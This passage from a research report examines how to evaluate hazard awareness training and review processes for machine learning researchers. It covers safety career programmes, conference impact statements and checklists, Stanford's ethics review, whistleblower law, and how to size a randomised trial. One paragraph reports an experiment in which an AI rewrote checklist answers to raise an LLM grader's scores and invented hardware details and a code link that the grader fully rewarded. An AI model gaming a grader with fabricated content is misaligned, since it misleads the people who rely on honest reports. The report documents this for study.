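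The 6% is a more believable estimate than the 37%, though it still depends on guesswork. During those two years ChatGPT appeared, public interest grew, and the number of safety jobs increased. Any of these could have led someone with no plans in January 2022 to change direction. BlueDot reports nothing about the 108 applicants who received no offer, although it could have looked them up in the same way. If 20% of them had also moved into safety work, who applied would explain much of the apparent gain.

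More recent figures are less informative. BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but it doesn't define the term. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours, and many people presumably take one because they are already looking for a job in the field.

MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people with established AI safety researchers for about 12 weeks, selects far more strictly. According to an analysis by MATS, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. MATS scored applicants on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and mentors then ranked those who remained. In its call for applications, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. People who pass such a selection would often have found good jobs in the field without the fellowship.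 The 80% therefore shows that graduates tend to stay in safety work, but not how many of them are there because of MATS.

The fellowship's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 has the same difficulty and some others. MATS warns that the 123 respondents were probably the more engaged and successful alumni. The analysis also contradicts itself. The text puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, but its table, which covers 106 people, implies about 95%. The text also reports that alumni credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV more often than with new skills, but the table shows 32 mentions of skills, 30 of the CV and 24 of connections. The survey therefore gives funders conflicting evidence about whether to pay for teaching or for introductions.

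An outside evaluator can trace alumni without relying on those who choose to respond. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the research firm Arb Research looked into the careers of 101 people who had attended three rounds of the camp, where participants work on safety projects in teams. It compared their involvement in safety research before and after the camp, and judged whether each person whose involvement had grown would have succeeded without it. This is better evidence than a survey of volunteers, but it still rests on the firm's judgement about each person, because the firm followed no comparable group who did not attend. The camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and some were probably on their way into the field.

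Following rejected applicants would improve on all of these estimates and take little work, since programmes already have their names and scores. Applicants who only just missed a place are the most useful to follow, because they differ least from those who only just got in.

### Warnings may also attract people who want to build AI

Some critics think that programmes like these can make matters worse. A listener may accept the warning that AI will be enormously capable without accepting that it will be dangerous. Someone who comes away believing that AI will soon be able to run a company has a reason to build such AI. Even a listener who accepts both claims may join a leading AI company to make its product safer, and end up making it more capable.

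The best-known evidence comes from the history of the AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the earliest and most insistent writers on the danger of extinction from AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing him, and we can't tell from a few founders how warnings affect people on average, though a few founders can have a large effect.

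Gates's interviews offer some support for the idea that people are more easily convinced that very general AI will exist than that it is dangerous. Before presenting the two arguments about risk, Gates described recent progress and asked whether very general AI would ever exist. About 75% of participants said at some point that it would, while about 60% accepted each argument about risk at some point. Of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never exist, 9 also estimated when it might, and some of them seem to have changed their minds as they talked. Nobody checked whether any participants later did more ambitious work on AI capabilities.

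Some graduates of safety programmes help build AI. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS identified three people from its earlier cohorts who described themselves as working on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires most of its general ability, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third supported start-ups meant to improve safety.

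Three people are not many, but counts like this depend on how alumni describe their own jobs. Employers' names don't reliably show what kind of work alumni do either. BlueDot Impact says that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, a total that combines two companies that build advanced AI with a government body that tests it. In the table from the 2025 MATS survey, about 81% of respondents worked at a frontier lab (a company at the leading edge of AI) and about 95% at an AI safety organisation, so most respondents must have been counted in both categories.

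People who run such programmes can reply that the leading companies employ safety researchers, and that somebody has to do that work where the most advanced models are. They can also argue that the companies hire engineers easily, so one more or fewer makes little difference to how fast AI advances, while a good safety researcher is harder to replace. Supporting that argument would require evidence about how hard both kinds of job are to fill. If 2,200 people compete for 120 fellowships, some safety jobs may also be easy to fill, and a programme that places a graduate in one of them mostly changes who does the work.

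The objection was probably strongest when few people took powerful AI seriously. A researcher in 2026 hardly needs a safety course to learn that AI is capable or that AI companies pay well. The objection also applies much more to courses about the future of AI than to a session about the hazards of a particular project. A researcher is unlikely to take up voice cloning because a colleague explained how scammers use it. For a careers programme, the risk that graduates go into capabilities work is still worth measuring. The programme could ask graduates how they spend their time, and have someone who doesn't know which programme they attended sort the answers into safety work, capabilities work and neither.

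### A new career is different from more careful work

Suppose Mara attends a course on AI risk, leaves her speech group, and joins an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. BlueDot or MATS would count her as a success, and she may well do more good there. But the weights of her voice model could still be online, and changing jobs doesn't require her to think about who is using them. If she had stayed, asked for a review and released the model in stages, the programmes would have recorded no effect.

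Almost all the reported outcomes concern involvement in AI safety. Arkose asked about it directly, and MATS and BlueDot count jobs, papers or funding. Gates asked about new actions at work, which could include more careful conduct in the same job, but the 12 reported actions aren't described, so it is impossible to tell whether any were of that kind. This research therefore provides no usable estimate of how often courses and conversations lead people to ask for a review, add a safeguard or delay a release.

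Moving into safety research doesn't guarantee careful conduct either. Safety researchers sometimes build the attacks they want to prevent, and few of the papers that Happe and Cito audited reported a concrete safeguard. People who have just changed fields to reduce risk may be less likely to think they need hazard awareness training, but they may need it as much as anyone.

The two goals can conflict. The people most worried about the work around them are the most likely to leave after a course, and they may also be the ones who would have raised concerns. If Mara leaves her group for a safety organisation, the programme gains a placement, but the group may post its next model without anyone asking who might use it.

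## Add prompts, review and ways to raise a concern

A researcher who has noticed a hazard may still do nothing about it. They may notice it too late, after the model is finished and a conference has accepted the paper. People who ignore the hazard may face no penalty, while those who raise it may lose time, a publication or a job, as many of the biologists surveyed by Greene and colleagues feared. Researchers may also expect the head of their group to go ahead anyway. A course can't remove these obstacles, but an organisation can add prompts during the work, a review whose result has consequences, and a safe way to raise a concern.

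The most encouraging evidence is for review tied to funding, though much of it is self-reported by researchers at one university. Prompts at publication seem mostly to have changed what authors write. Nobody appears to have measured whether legal protection makes AI researchers more likely to speak up.

### Impact statements were short and leaned towards benefits

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. Researchers effectively opted out in 185 papers (10%), some by writing only "Not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3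 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author who mentions a use in health care probably means it as a benefit without saying so. They also counted 113 uses of "malicious", so at most 6% of the statements contained the word, although authors could have described misuse in other words.

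*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports a similar pattern from a closer reading of 300 statements. Of these, 30% discussed efficiency, 24% bias and 19% privacy, while 6% discussed effects on the media, especially misinformation. Some authors listed only benefits, and others added a brief caveat at the end. One team argued that its method merely improved on existing ones and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. Mara could write the same about her voice model without having to check whether it was true.

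Both studies cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half less than one. Some said that thinking about the question was the most valuable part. A statement is at best evidence that authors recognised a harm (level 2b), and they may have recognised it before anyone asked. Neither study examined whether writing the statement led anyone to change a project.

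The conference also introduced a more forceful measure that year, an ethics review. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets. Unlike removing a dataset, revising the statement may not change the research.

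### A checklist replaced the statement

In 2021 the organisers dropped the compulsory section and added a checklist on good research practice. It included a question on whether the authors had discussed any negative effects on society. The 2020 statements hadn't counted towards the page limit, but from 2021 any such discussion did. Authors got an extra page, which they could also use for results.

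The checklist is still compulsory. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) doesn't require a separate section on impact but expects authors to consider possible harms. In its code of ethics, it tells researchers to disclose whether their approach could help people commit fraud or impersonate public figures, which closely matches Mara's case. It also tells anyone releasing a model with a high risk of misuse to add safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access.

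Enforcement depends mainly on reviewers. They can flag a paper for an ethics committee, whose members comment on it but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. People can also report breaches of the code to a hotline, and the conference can investigate after publication and revoke a paper's published status.

Authors face little threat of rejection over their checklist answers. *FormCoach* (2025) reproduces that year's instructions, under which the conference rejected any paper without a checklist but generally didn't reject one for answering "No". That leniency is sensible, because authors who expect a penalty for an honest "No" will write "Yes". But it also means Mara could admit to having no safeguards and still publish.

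*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes similar requirements at other conferences, including ICML and the main conferences on computer vision and language processing. Some language conferences have gone further. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would appear with their completed checklists and that misleading answers could lead to rejection without review. Publishing the answers lets outsiders check them, for example by trying the download link if Mara writes that only vetted groups can download her weights.

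### Ask the questions while the project can still change

Authors usually fill in a conference checklist after they have built the model and finished most of the experiments. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office designed a prompt for earlier use. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes this prompt, a free web form with 15 questions for people who work with microorganisms. Researchers answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and each question comes with an explanation and examples from published research.

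Eleven questions are about the organism, including whether the project could make it spread more easily or resist treatment. Another is whether others could use the resulting knowledge or technology maliciously. The last three are about possible damage to the environment, the economy and society.

A researcher who answers "yes" or "unknown" to any question goes to a biorisk management adviser, a staff member who advises on safety and security. The two may then assess the risk and agree on a plan to reduce it. If they can't settle the matter, it can go to a committee. Fifteen "no" answers mean that dual-use potential is unlikely but not ruled out. Vennis and colleagues recommend using the form when applying for a grant, after important changes or unexpected results, and before publication.

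Most of the biological questions don't apply directly to machine learning, but a few adapt well. The versions below are untested, and Mara's answers are invented.

| Subject of the Quickscan question | Version for a voice model | Mara's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Range of hosts the organism can infect | Can the model copy voices that existing tools can't, for instance from shorter recordings? | Unknown |
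| Detection and diagnosis | Could its speech get past software that detects synthetic voices? | Unknown |
| Knowledge and technology | Could others use the code or weights to impersonate someone? | Yes |
| Economic consequences | Could misuse cost people or companies money? | Yes |

The "unknown" answers may be the most useful, because they give Mara something to test before she talks to a reviewer. The scoring rule would need more thought, because the original treats more "yes" answers as a sign that dual-use potential is more likely, while one serious hazard can matter more than several trivial ones. Almost any capable model would also get a "yes" on the third question, so sending every such project to a full committee would soon create a long queue. A ten-minute conversation with one reviewer could settle most of these cases.

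Vennis and colleagues asked experts whether the form's questions were clear and complete, but they report no test of whether people who use it notice more hazards or change their plans. The form keeps its answers on the user's computer, which protects sensitive information but prevents the biosecurity office from learning from them. An organisation could keep the answers private and still record when each researcher completed the form and whether a meeting followed.

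### An AI-written answer shows little about the author

An AI can now draft an impact statement or fill in a checklist in seconds. Even in 2024, a good answer was weak evidence of a good paper. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered NeurIPS authors a GPT-4-based assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements. Authors submitted 234 papers. In over 70% of the 78 responses to a survey afterwards, authors called the assistant useful, and in a similar share they said they would revise their paper or their answers. The authors had volunteered, and the survey measured their reactions and intentions (levels 1 and 3a).

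The researchers then had a second AI rewrite the authors' justifications to raise the assistant's scores, without changing the papers. After three attempts, average scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. The second AI had invented a description of the computer hardware in one answer and a link to a code repository in another, and the assistant gave both full marks. Newer models may catch more of these fabrications, but they also write more convincing ones.

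Many honest answers are too general to reveal much either. In its checklist, *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to check whether research can be reproduced, justifies its ethics answer with one sentence saying that the authors reviewed and followed the conference's code. That may be true, but a reader can't tell how much thought went into it. NeurIPS allows authors to use any tool to write their papers and holds them responsible for the content. A checklist answer is therefore useful for showing what the authors are willing to be held responsible for, but it doesn't show that any of them thought about misuse.

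An organisation can check things that are harder to produce with text alone. It can look at who has access to the weights, or have a reviewer spend ten minutes asking Mara why she arranged access that way. AI can still help with the earlier step of listing possible misuses of her model. Mara could then decide which ones are realistic and what to do about them. She should write down her own ideas first, or she may consider only what is on the AI's list.

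### Stanford made funding wait for a discussion of risks

In 2020 Stanford University began the Ethics and Society Review, which gave researchers a stronger incentive. They had to discuss their project's risks to society before the university's institute for human-centred AI would release their funding. The review was meant to cover the long-range effects of applying a study's results, which federal rules tell ordinary research ethics boards in the United States not to consider.

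Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review works. Applicants submit a statement, usually of a page or more, that names the main risks and says how the design of the project will reduce them. The organisers added the second requirement after early applicants used their statements to argue that the risks were unlikely. Once the institute has chosen the projects it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each statement. They can approve the project, ask for a written response, arrange a meeting or recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

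In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns, including all six that had applied for large grants. It eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panellists raised risks that the applicants hadn't mentioned. This fits with *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, a study of European grant applications, which describes researchers as generally poor at spotting ethical issues in their own work.

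Some of the resulting commitments were specific. When the panel asked whether schools might use one team's planned AI tutor to replace teachers, the team agreed to design it on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Other commitments were weaker. A team developing a sensor for stress at work first promised to take privacy seriously. After a meeting and a second response, the panel accepted a commitment to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper, which might influence other researchers but wouldn't stop an employer from misusing the sensor.

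In a survey after Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project. The review's website gives a 95% confidence interval of 37–77%. Interviews with 16 researchers supported a more cautious conclusion.

| What the researcher reported | Number of interviewees |
|---|---|
| A specific change to the project | 4 |
| No specific change yet, but expected the review to shape the project | 6 |
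| No change | 5 |
| The review could have changed the project, but data collection was already finished | 1 |

Two of the four described large changes, and one of those said the team might reorganise the whole project around privacy. Another of the four had changed how the team handled privacy and dual use. These are self-reports of practice (level 3b). The figure of 4 out of 16 is probably a better guide to early changes than 58%, because people had to say what had changed. The last row also shows why a review should come early, even when it happens before the grant is paid.

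Besides the threat of losing money, fear of embarrassment may help make the review work. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel. This is only one team, but it spent longer than many NeurIPS authors, who spent less than an hour on their statements. All the respondents said they would go through the review again, though 37% of those the panel hadn't asked for a response would do so only if required.

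The study had no comparison group and did not measure what researchers did beforehand. Some researchers had applied for the grants because of the review, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics. Bernstein and colleagues also designed the process they were evaluating, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. They planned to revisit each project in its annual grant report, which could show whether teams had kept their promises, but had no results yet.

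By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, and had identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. An example in the application form led the team to realise that someone could use the software to design poisons. Panellists asked for stronger precautions, so the researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. But Stanford HAI chose this case as an illustration and gave no new figures on how often projects changed. No later evaluation with a comparison group appears to exist.

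### After a late review, most authors left the research as it was

Conference reviewers can also demand changes, but their influence ends when they reject the paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 submissions to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The researchers matched 446 of them to later public versions and compared each version with the original submission.

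| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in how the authors described or discussed the work | 153 | 34% |
| In the methods, in procedures such as consent or release, or in both | 76 | 17% |

In the last group, authors had removed information that identified people, added safety tests or changed who could get the data. These changes are evidence of what authors did, which makes this study stronger than one that only asks them. But it can't show which changes the flags caused, because authors might have made some of them anyway, and Nishi and colleagues didn't compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones.

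Some of the 83% who left the research itself unchanged already had suitable precautions in place, and in other cases the reviewers may have been wrong about the hazard. The study leaves out accepted papers, and also projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It covers all kinds of ethical concern, so it can't show how authors respond to warnings about misuse in particular.

Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Usually only one reviewer had raised the concern, so a new set of reviewers might not notice it. The researchers also interviewed three authors. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip.

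Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences review the ethics of some projects before the work is done. An employer can do both more easily than a conference. It can attach a reviewer's concern to the project's record, where it will stay even if Mara submits her paper elsewhere, and it can keep the weights private until someone has dealt with the concern.

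The 58% figure for Stanford's review comes from researchers' opinions and the 17% figure from comparing documents, so the difference doesn't show that Stanford's review works better. But both studies suggest that a review should begin while the plan can still change and keep its influence until release.

### Many people who notice a problem lack the power to fix it

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had encountered at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and privacy. What participants could do depended on their personal security and their employer's incentives, and even engineers in fairly strong positions often couldn't resolve the problem. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching workers to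 identify issues isn't enough because they also need power, including collective power, to get them resolved.

The study concerns people who already had something to report, so it doesn't show how common such experiences are. *People, Power and Technology* (2019), a survey by the British think tank Doteveryone, gives a rough idea. Among about 1,000 technology workers in the United Kingdom, 28% had seen decisions about a technology that they thought could harm people or society, and 18% of those had left their company as a result. Among people working in AI, 59% had seen such decisions, and 27% of those had left. These are self-reports, and the survey didn't establish whether the decisions were harmful. It also predates the current generation of AI.

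People whose job is to raise ethical issues have trouble too. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for putting AI ethics into practice. These workers struggled to get attention when teams were focused on launching products, and to show progress when managers wanted numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising an issue could put them at considerable personal risk, especially if they were from marginalised groups.

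Training can help someone like Mara phrase a concern, but it can't give her the authority to delay a release. The head of her group can do that with a simple rule that lets any member pause a release for two weeks by writing to a named reviewer outside the group. The reviewer would have to reply within a few days and give reasons. Mara could still lose the argument, but a senior colleague could no longer end it by ignoring her.

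### The law protects some reports about AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects some staff at the largest AI developers, those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not punish employees responsible for handling critical safety risks who report certain dangers, or use contracts to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

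Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. Other staff may be protected by the state's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

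Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive bans retaliation and lets people go straight to the authorities. Private employers with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months. The AI Act excludes systems and models developed solely for scientific research, so it won't cover every university project.

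Neither law would clearly help Mara. She works at a university, her model is far below California's threshold, and releasing it may be legal even if scammers are likely to use it. The NeurIPS hotline could take a report about a breach of the conference's code, but the conference can't stop the head of her group from giving her a bad reference. Most concerns that hazard awareness training teaches people to notice will be like Mara's, so an organisation needs its own rule against retaliation. The rule should cover honest concerns about lawful work, including those that turn out to be mistaken.

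Some people give up on internal channels or decide that they aren't enough. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, speaking for himself and not the company, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety (September 2026), in *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

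The two men who resigned publicly didn't need a course to notice the risks. Their resignations don't show how well the companies' internal channels work, because people whose concerns were resolved had no reason to resign. But when someone leaves in protest, the company loses a person who was willing to object. An employer could ask everyone who leaves whether they had raised a safety concern and what happened to it.

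### Reviews and channels still depend on people who notice

Widder and colleagues' findings support the view that institutions matter more than individual awareness, as does the experiment in which engineers wrote less biased programs when given better data. For example, if an upload page keeps every new model private until a reviewer approves it, Mara doesn't have to remember the risk of fraud or find the courage to mention it.

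Prompts, reviews and ways to raise a concern still depend on somebody recognising the hazard. Stanford's panel could point out new risks because its members knew what to look for. The Quickscan depends on researchers who can answer its questions, and California's protection covers only employees who have reason to believe that something is dangerous. A compulsory review moves part of the task of recognising hazards from authors to reviewers, who may be no better at it. Biology journals, for example, hardly ever flagged a manuscript as a security concern, and nobody knows how many they should have flagged.

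The two depend on each other. For example, if 40% of researchers with a hazardous project notice the hazard, and 25% of those ask for a review, then 10% of the whole group ask for one (0.40 × 0.25).

| Change | Notice the hazard | Ask, if they notice | Ask overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Training improves noticing | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| An easier, safer channel | 40% | 50% | 20% |
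| Both | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The numbers are invented, and in practice the two steps affect each other. People may stop looking for hazards if they can't do anything about them, and a reviewer who gives useful answers may encourage them to look harder. But if nobody is available to review a project, the second percentage is close to zero, so even excellent training will produce hardly any reviews.

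An organisation that has neither training nor review should therefore appoint a reviewer first, give them the power to hold a release, and protect people who raise concerns. It can then train researchers to use the review. The reviewer should take the course too, because even a polite, well-timed request from Mara will achieve little if the reviewer has never thought about voice fraud.

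## Test the programme

An organisation that has a reviewer and a course can test whether the course changes behaviour by training research groups in random order and comparing those already trained with those still waiting. Nobody appears to have tested hazard awareness training for machine learning researchers this way. The main obstacle is that a fair test for an effect of plausible size needs about 400 researchers, more than many sites have.

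### Randomise research groups and train half of them later

The closest precedent dealt with authorship and data management. In *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 34 university laboratories to hold two guided conversations about their own projects or to carry on as usual. Four and a half months later, members of the trained laboratories reported more respectful discussion and were more likely to say that their laboratory had an authorship policy. Van den Hoven and colleagues call this trial a rare attempt to assess behaviour outside the classroom. But all the results came from surveys, and the trial's researchers later acknowledged that they had not checked whether research practices changed.

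A trial of hazard awareness training could copy the random assignment and count something people do:

1. Choose one main behaviour and write down how to count it. In Mara's department, it could be the share of researchers who ask for at least one review before a release within six months.
2. Count it for six months before announcing the course.
3. List all the research groups, match them roughly by size and number of past releases, and randomly choose half of them.
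4. Train the chosen groups now, and promise the others the same course in a year.
5. Count the behaviour again six and twelve months after the training, then train the second half.

Randomising whole groups makes sense because colleagues talk. If Mara took the course and the doctoral student at the next desk did not, the student would soon hear most of it. Cowgill and colleagues had to adapt their experiment on biased programs to deal with cheating and leaks of this kind.

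The evaluator should assign all the groups at once. Plemmons and colleagues mostly enrolled laboratories one at a time and alternated their assignments within each department, so anyone who knew the last assignment could predict the next. The second half should wait the full year before taking the course. If they took it after six months, both halves would already be trained at the twelve-month count.

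The main comparison has to include everyone in the original groups, even people who skipped the course or released nothing. If it left out people without a release, it would miss the effect of a course that persuaded Mara to drop a dangerous one. Leaving out people who skipped the course would bring back the selection effect that randomising removes. Attendance is still worth recording, because a course can't do much for people who don't attend. Plemmons and colleagues did not record it.

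Relying on volunteers is another problem. At the main university in the 2020 trial, only 7% of invited laboratories completed the study, even with a $1,000 travel grant for each. An organisation that intends to train everybody can avoid this by making the course compulsory and randomising when people take it.

Some managers will object to withholding training from half the staff. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) say in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* that delaying a programme mainly for research is justified only if there is real doubt about whether it works. The evidence on ethics courses leaves plenty of doubt. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* adds that randomising the order raises few ethical problems when every site will get the programme but they can't all get it at once. A department with one trainer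 is already in that position.

### Choose measures that are hard to fake

The table compares six ways to measure the result. The ratings are judgements, and costs will depend on what records an organisation already keeps.

| Measure | Outcome level | Cost | Main source of bias | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 2b | Low | It tests recall, often of exactly what the course taught | Ask a chatbot |
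| Written case | 2b or 3a | Low | The case itself suggests that there is something to find | Give the answer the organisers want |
| Project plans, rated blind | 3b, if they are real plans | High | Raters may recognise phrases from the course, and plans can differ from what people do | Add a paragraph about misuse |
| Review requests | 3b | Low once a system logs them | Informal advice goes uncounted | Send short, empty requests |
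| Release decisions | 3b | Moderate | Projects differ in how much caution they need | Call a full release a "staged" one |
| Practice task with a planted hazard | Between 2b and 3b | High | People may suspect a test | Tell colleagues what to look for |

The number of review requests is the best main measure for most programmes, for the same reasons that requesting review is a good behaviour to target. To discourage empty requests, two raters who don't know which groups took the course can score a sample of all requests. They might check whether each one names a specific hazard and proposes something to do about it. If the upload page already requires everyone to request a review, the count can't rise, so the evaluator could instead record how early in the project each request arrives.

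Testing people with a written case takes less work than it sounds. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training* (Mumford, 2017) describes a format in which people read about a situation in their own field, then choose two of 8 to 12 possible responses to each new event. Mumford classes this as a measure of performance, partly because real breaches are rare and hard to study ethically. But people are still answering a test, and picking "ask for a review" from a list is easier than thinking of it.

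A practice task comes closer to real work. In a task for Mara's group, an AI agent has prepared a small set of voice recordings for release and asks the participant to approve the upload. The consent forms in the folder allow only medical use. The evaluator records whether the participant approves the upload, fixes the problem or asks for help. Half the participants should get a harmless version in which the forms allow public release. The department will need several versions of the task because participants will tell their colleagues about the first one.

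A quiz is useful mainly as a check. If scores don't rise, the course probably taught people little, and there is no reason to expect their behaviour to change.

### Work out how many people the trial needs

Before choosing a sample size, evaluators have to decide how much risk to accept of a false positive and of missing a real effect. At 5% two-sided significance, a useless course has a 5% chance of appearing to help or harm. At 80% power, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size it was designed to find. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard normal curve, and both formulas below use the square of their sum, about 7.85.

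For an outcome on a scale, such as a test score, the number of people in each arm (the trained or the waiting half) depends on the effect size d:

people per arm = 2 × 7.85 ÷ d²

The average effect in the 2017 meta-analysis of ethics courses was 0.48. Detecting an effect that large takes 15.7 ÷ 0.48² = 68 people per arm, or about 70 after a small correction. The more cautious figure of 0.25 takes about 250 per arm, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

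For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone asked for a review, the formula uses the two shares, p₁ without training and p₂ with it:

people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose 5% of researchers would ask for a review without the course and 15% would after taking it. The 15% is the share of interviewed AI researchers who reported a new action at work. The formula then gives 138 people per arm, and a common variant gives 141. The number also depends on the starting rate, because detecting the same 10-point rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 people per arm. This is one reason to measure how often researchers already ask for a review before fixing the size of the trial.

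These numbers assume that the evaluator randomises people one by one. Members of a research group resemble one another because they share a head, a field and habits, so ten people from one group provide less information than ten people from ten groups. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation that lies between groups. At 0, colleagues are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 they all behave identically. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the number of people by the design effect:

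design effect = 1 + (people per group − 1) × ρ

For groups of ten and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. This raises the required sample from 141 people per arm to 205, or 21 groups.

| Effect the trial should detect | People per arm, randomised one by one | People per arm, in groups of ten (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.48 | About 70 | About 100 |
| d = 0.25 | About 250 | About 365 |
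| Rise from 5% to 15% | About 140 | About 205 |
| Rise from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 | About 3,360 |

The last row shows why rare events make poor outcome measures. If only one researcher in a hundred does something, a course that halved or doubled that rate would have an important effect, but no ordinary laboratory could detect it.

The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and it may be too low. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients’ satisfaction with care*, a plan for a workplace trial, used 0.037, from a study of Italian public servants. But *Evaluation of a targeted, theory-informed implementation intervention*, a trial in Australian emergency departments, found 0.12 for whether staff carried out a recommended memory check on patients with head injuries, and 0.02 for the patients' later anxiety. What professionals do may depend heavily on where they work, and whether researchers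 ask for a review probably depends on the head of their group. At 0.12, the trial proposed here would need about 295 people per arm instead of 205. The counts from before the course can provide a rough local estimate of the correlation.

Other adjustments can matter as much. If groups average ten people with a standard deviation of five, 205 becomes about 220. Rutterford and colleagues report advice to add one group to each arm when there are few groups. The number has to rise again to allow for people who leave during the year.

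Measuring the same people before the training can reduce the number of people the trial needs. For an outcome on a scale, if the groups' average scores before and after have a correlation of 0.6, the trial needs 36% fewer people (0.6² = 0.36).

Mumford suggests 25 people per group when comparing trained and untrained people. That may be enough to estimate each group's average stably, but it gives a trial 80% power only for an effect size of at least about 0.8. If the true effect were 0.48, the trial would miss it about 60% of the time, even without clustering. A small trial that finds "no significant effect" may therefore provide very little evidence about whether the course works.

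### Tell researchers what is being counted

A trial like this studies employees, so an ethics board should review it before it starts. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* summarises the Ottawa Statement, the first international guidance on the ethics of trials that randomise groups. The statement separates a gatekeeper's permission from participants' informed consent. The head of Mara's group can agree to the training dates, but that doesn't count as Mara's consent to take part in the research.

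Requiring consent can also shrink a trial. *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science* (Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus, 2026) reports a follow-up to the 2020 trial that required more than half the members of each laboratory to consent. Of the 36 laboratories whose heads enrolled, 16 did not meet this requirement.

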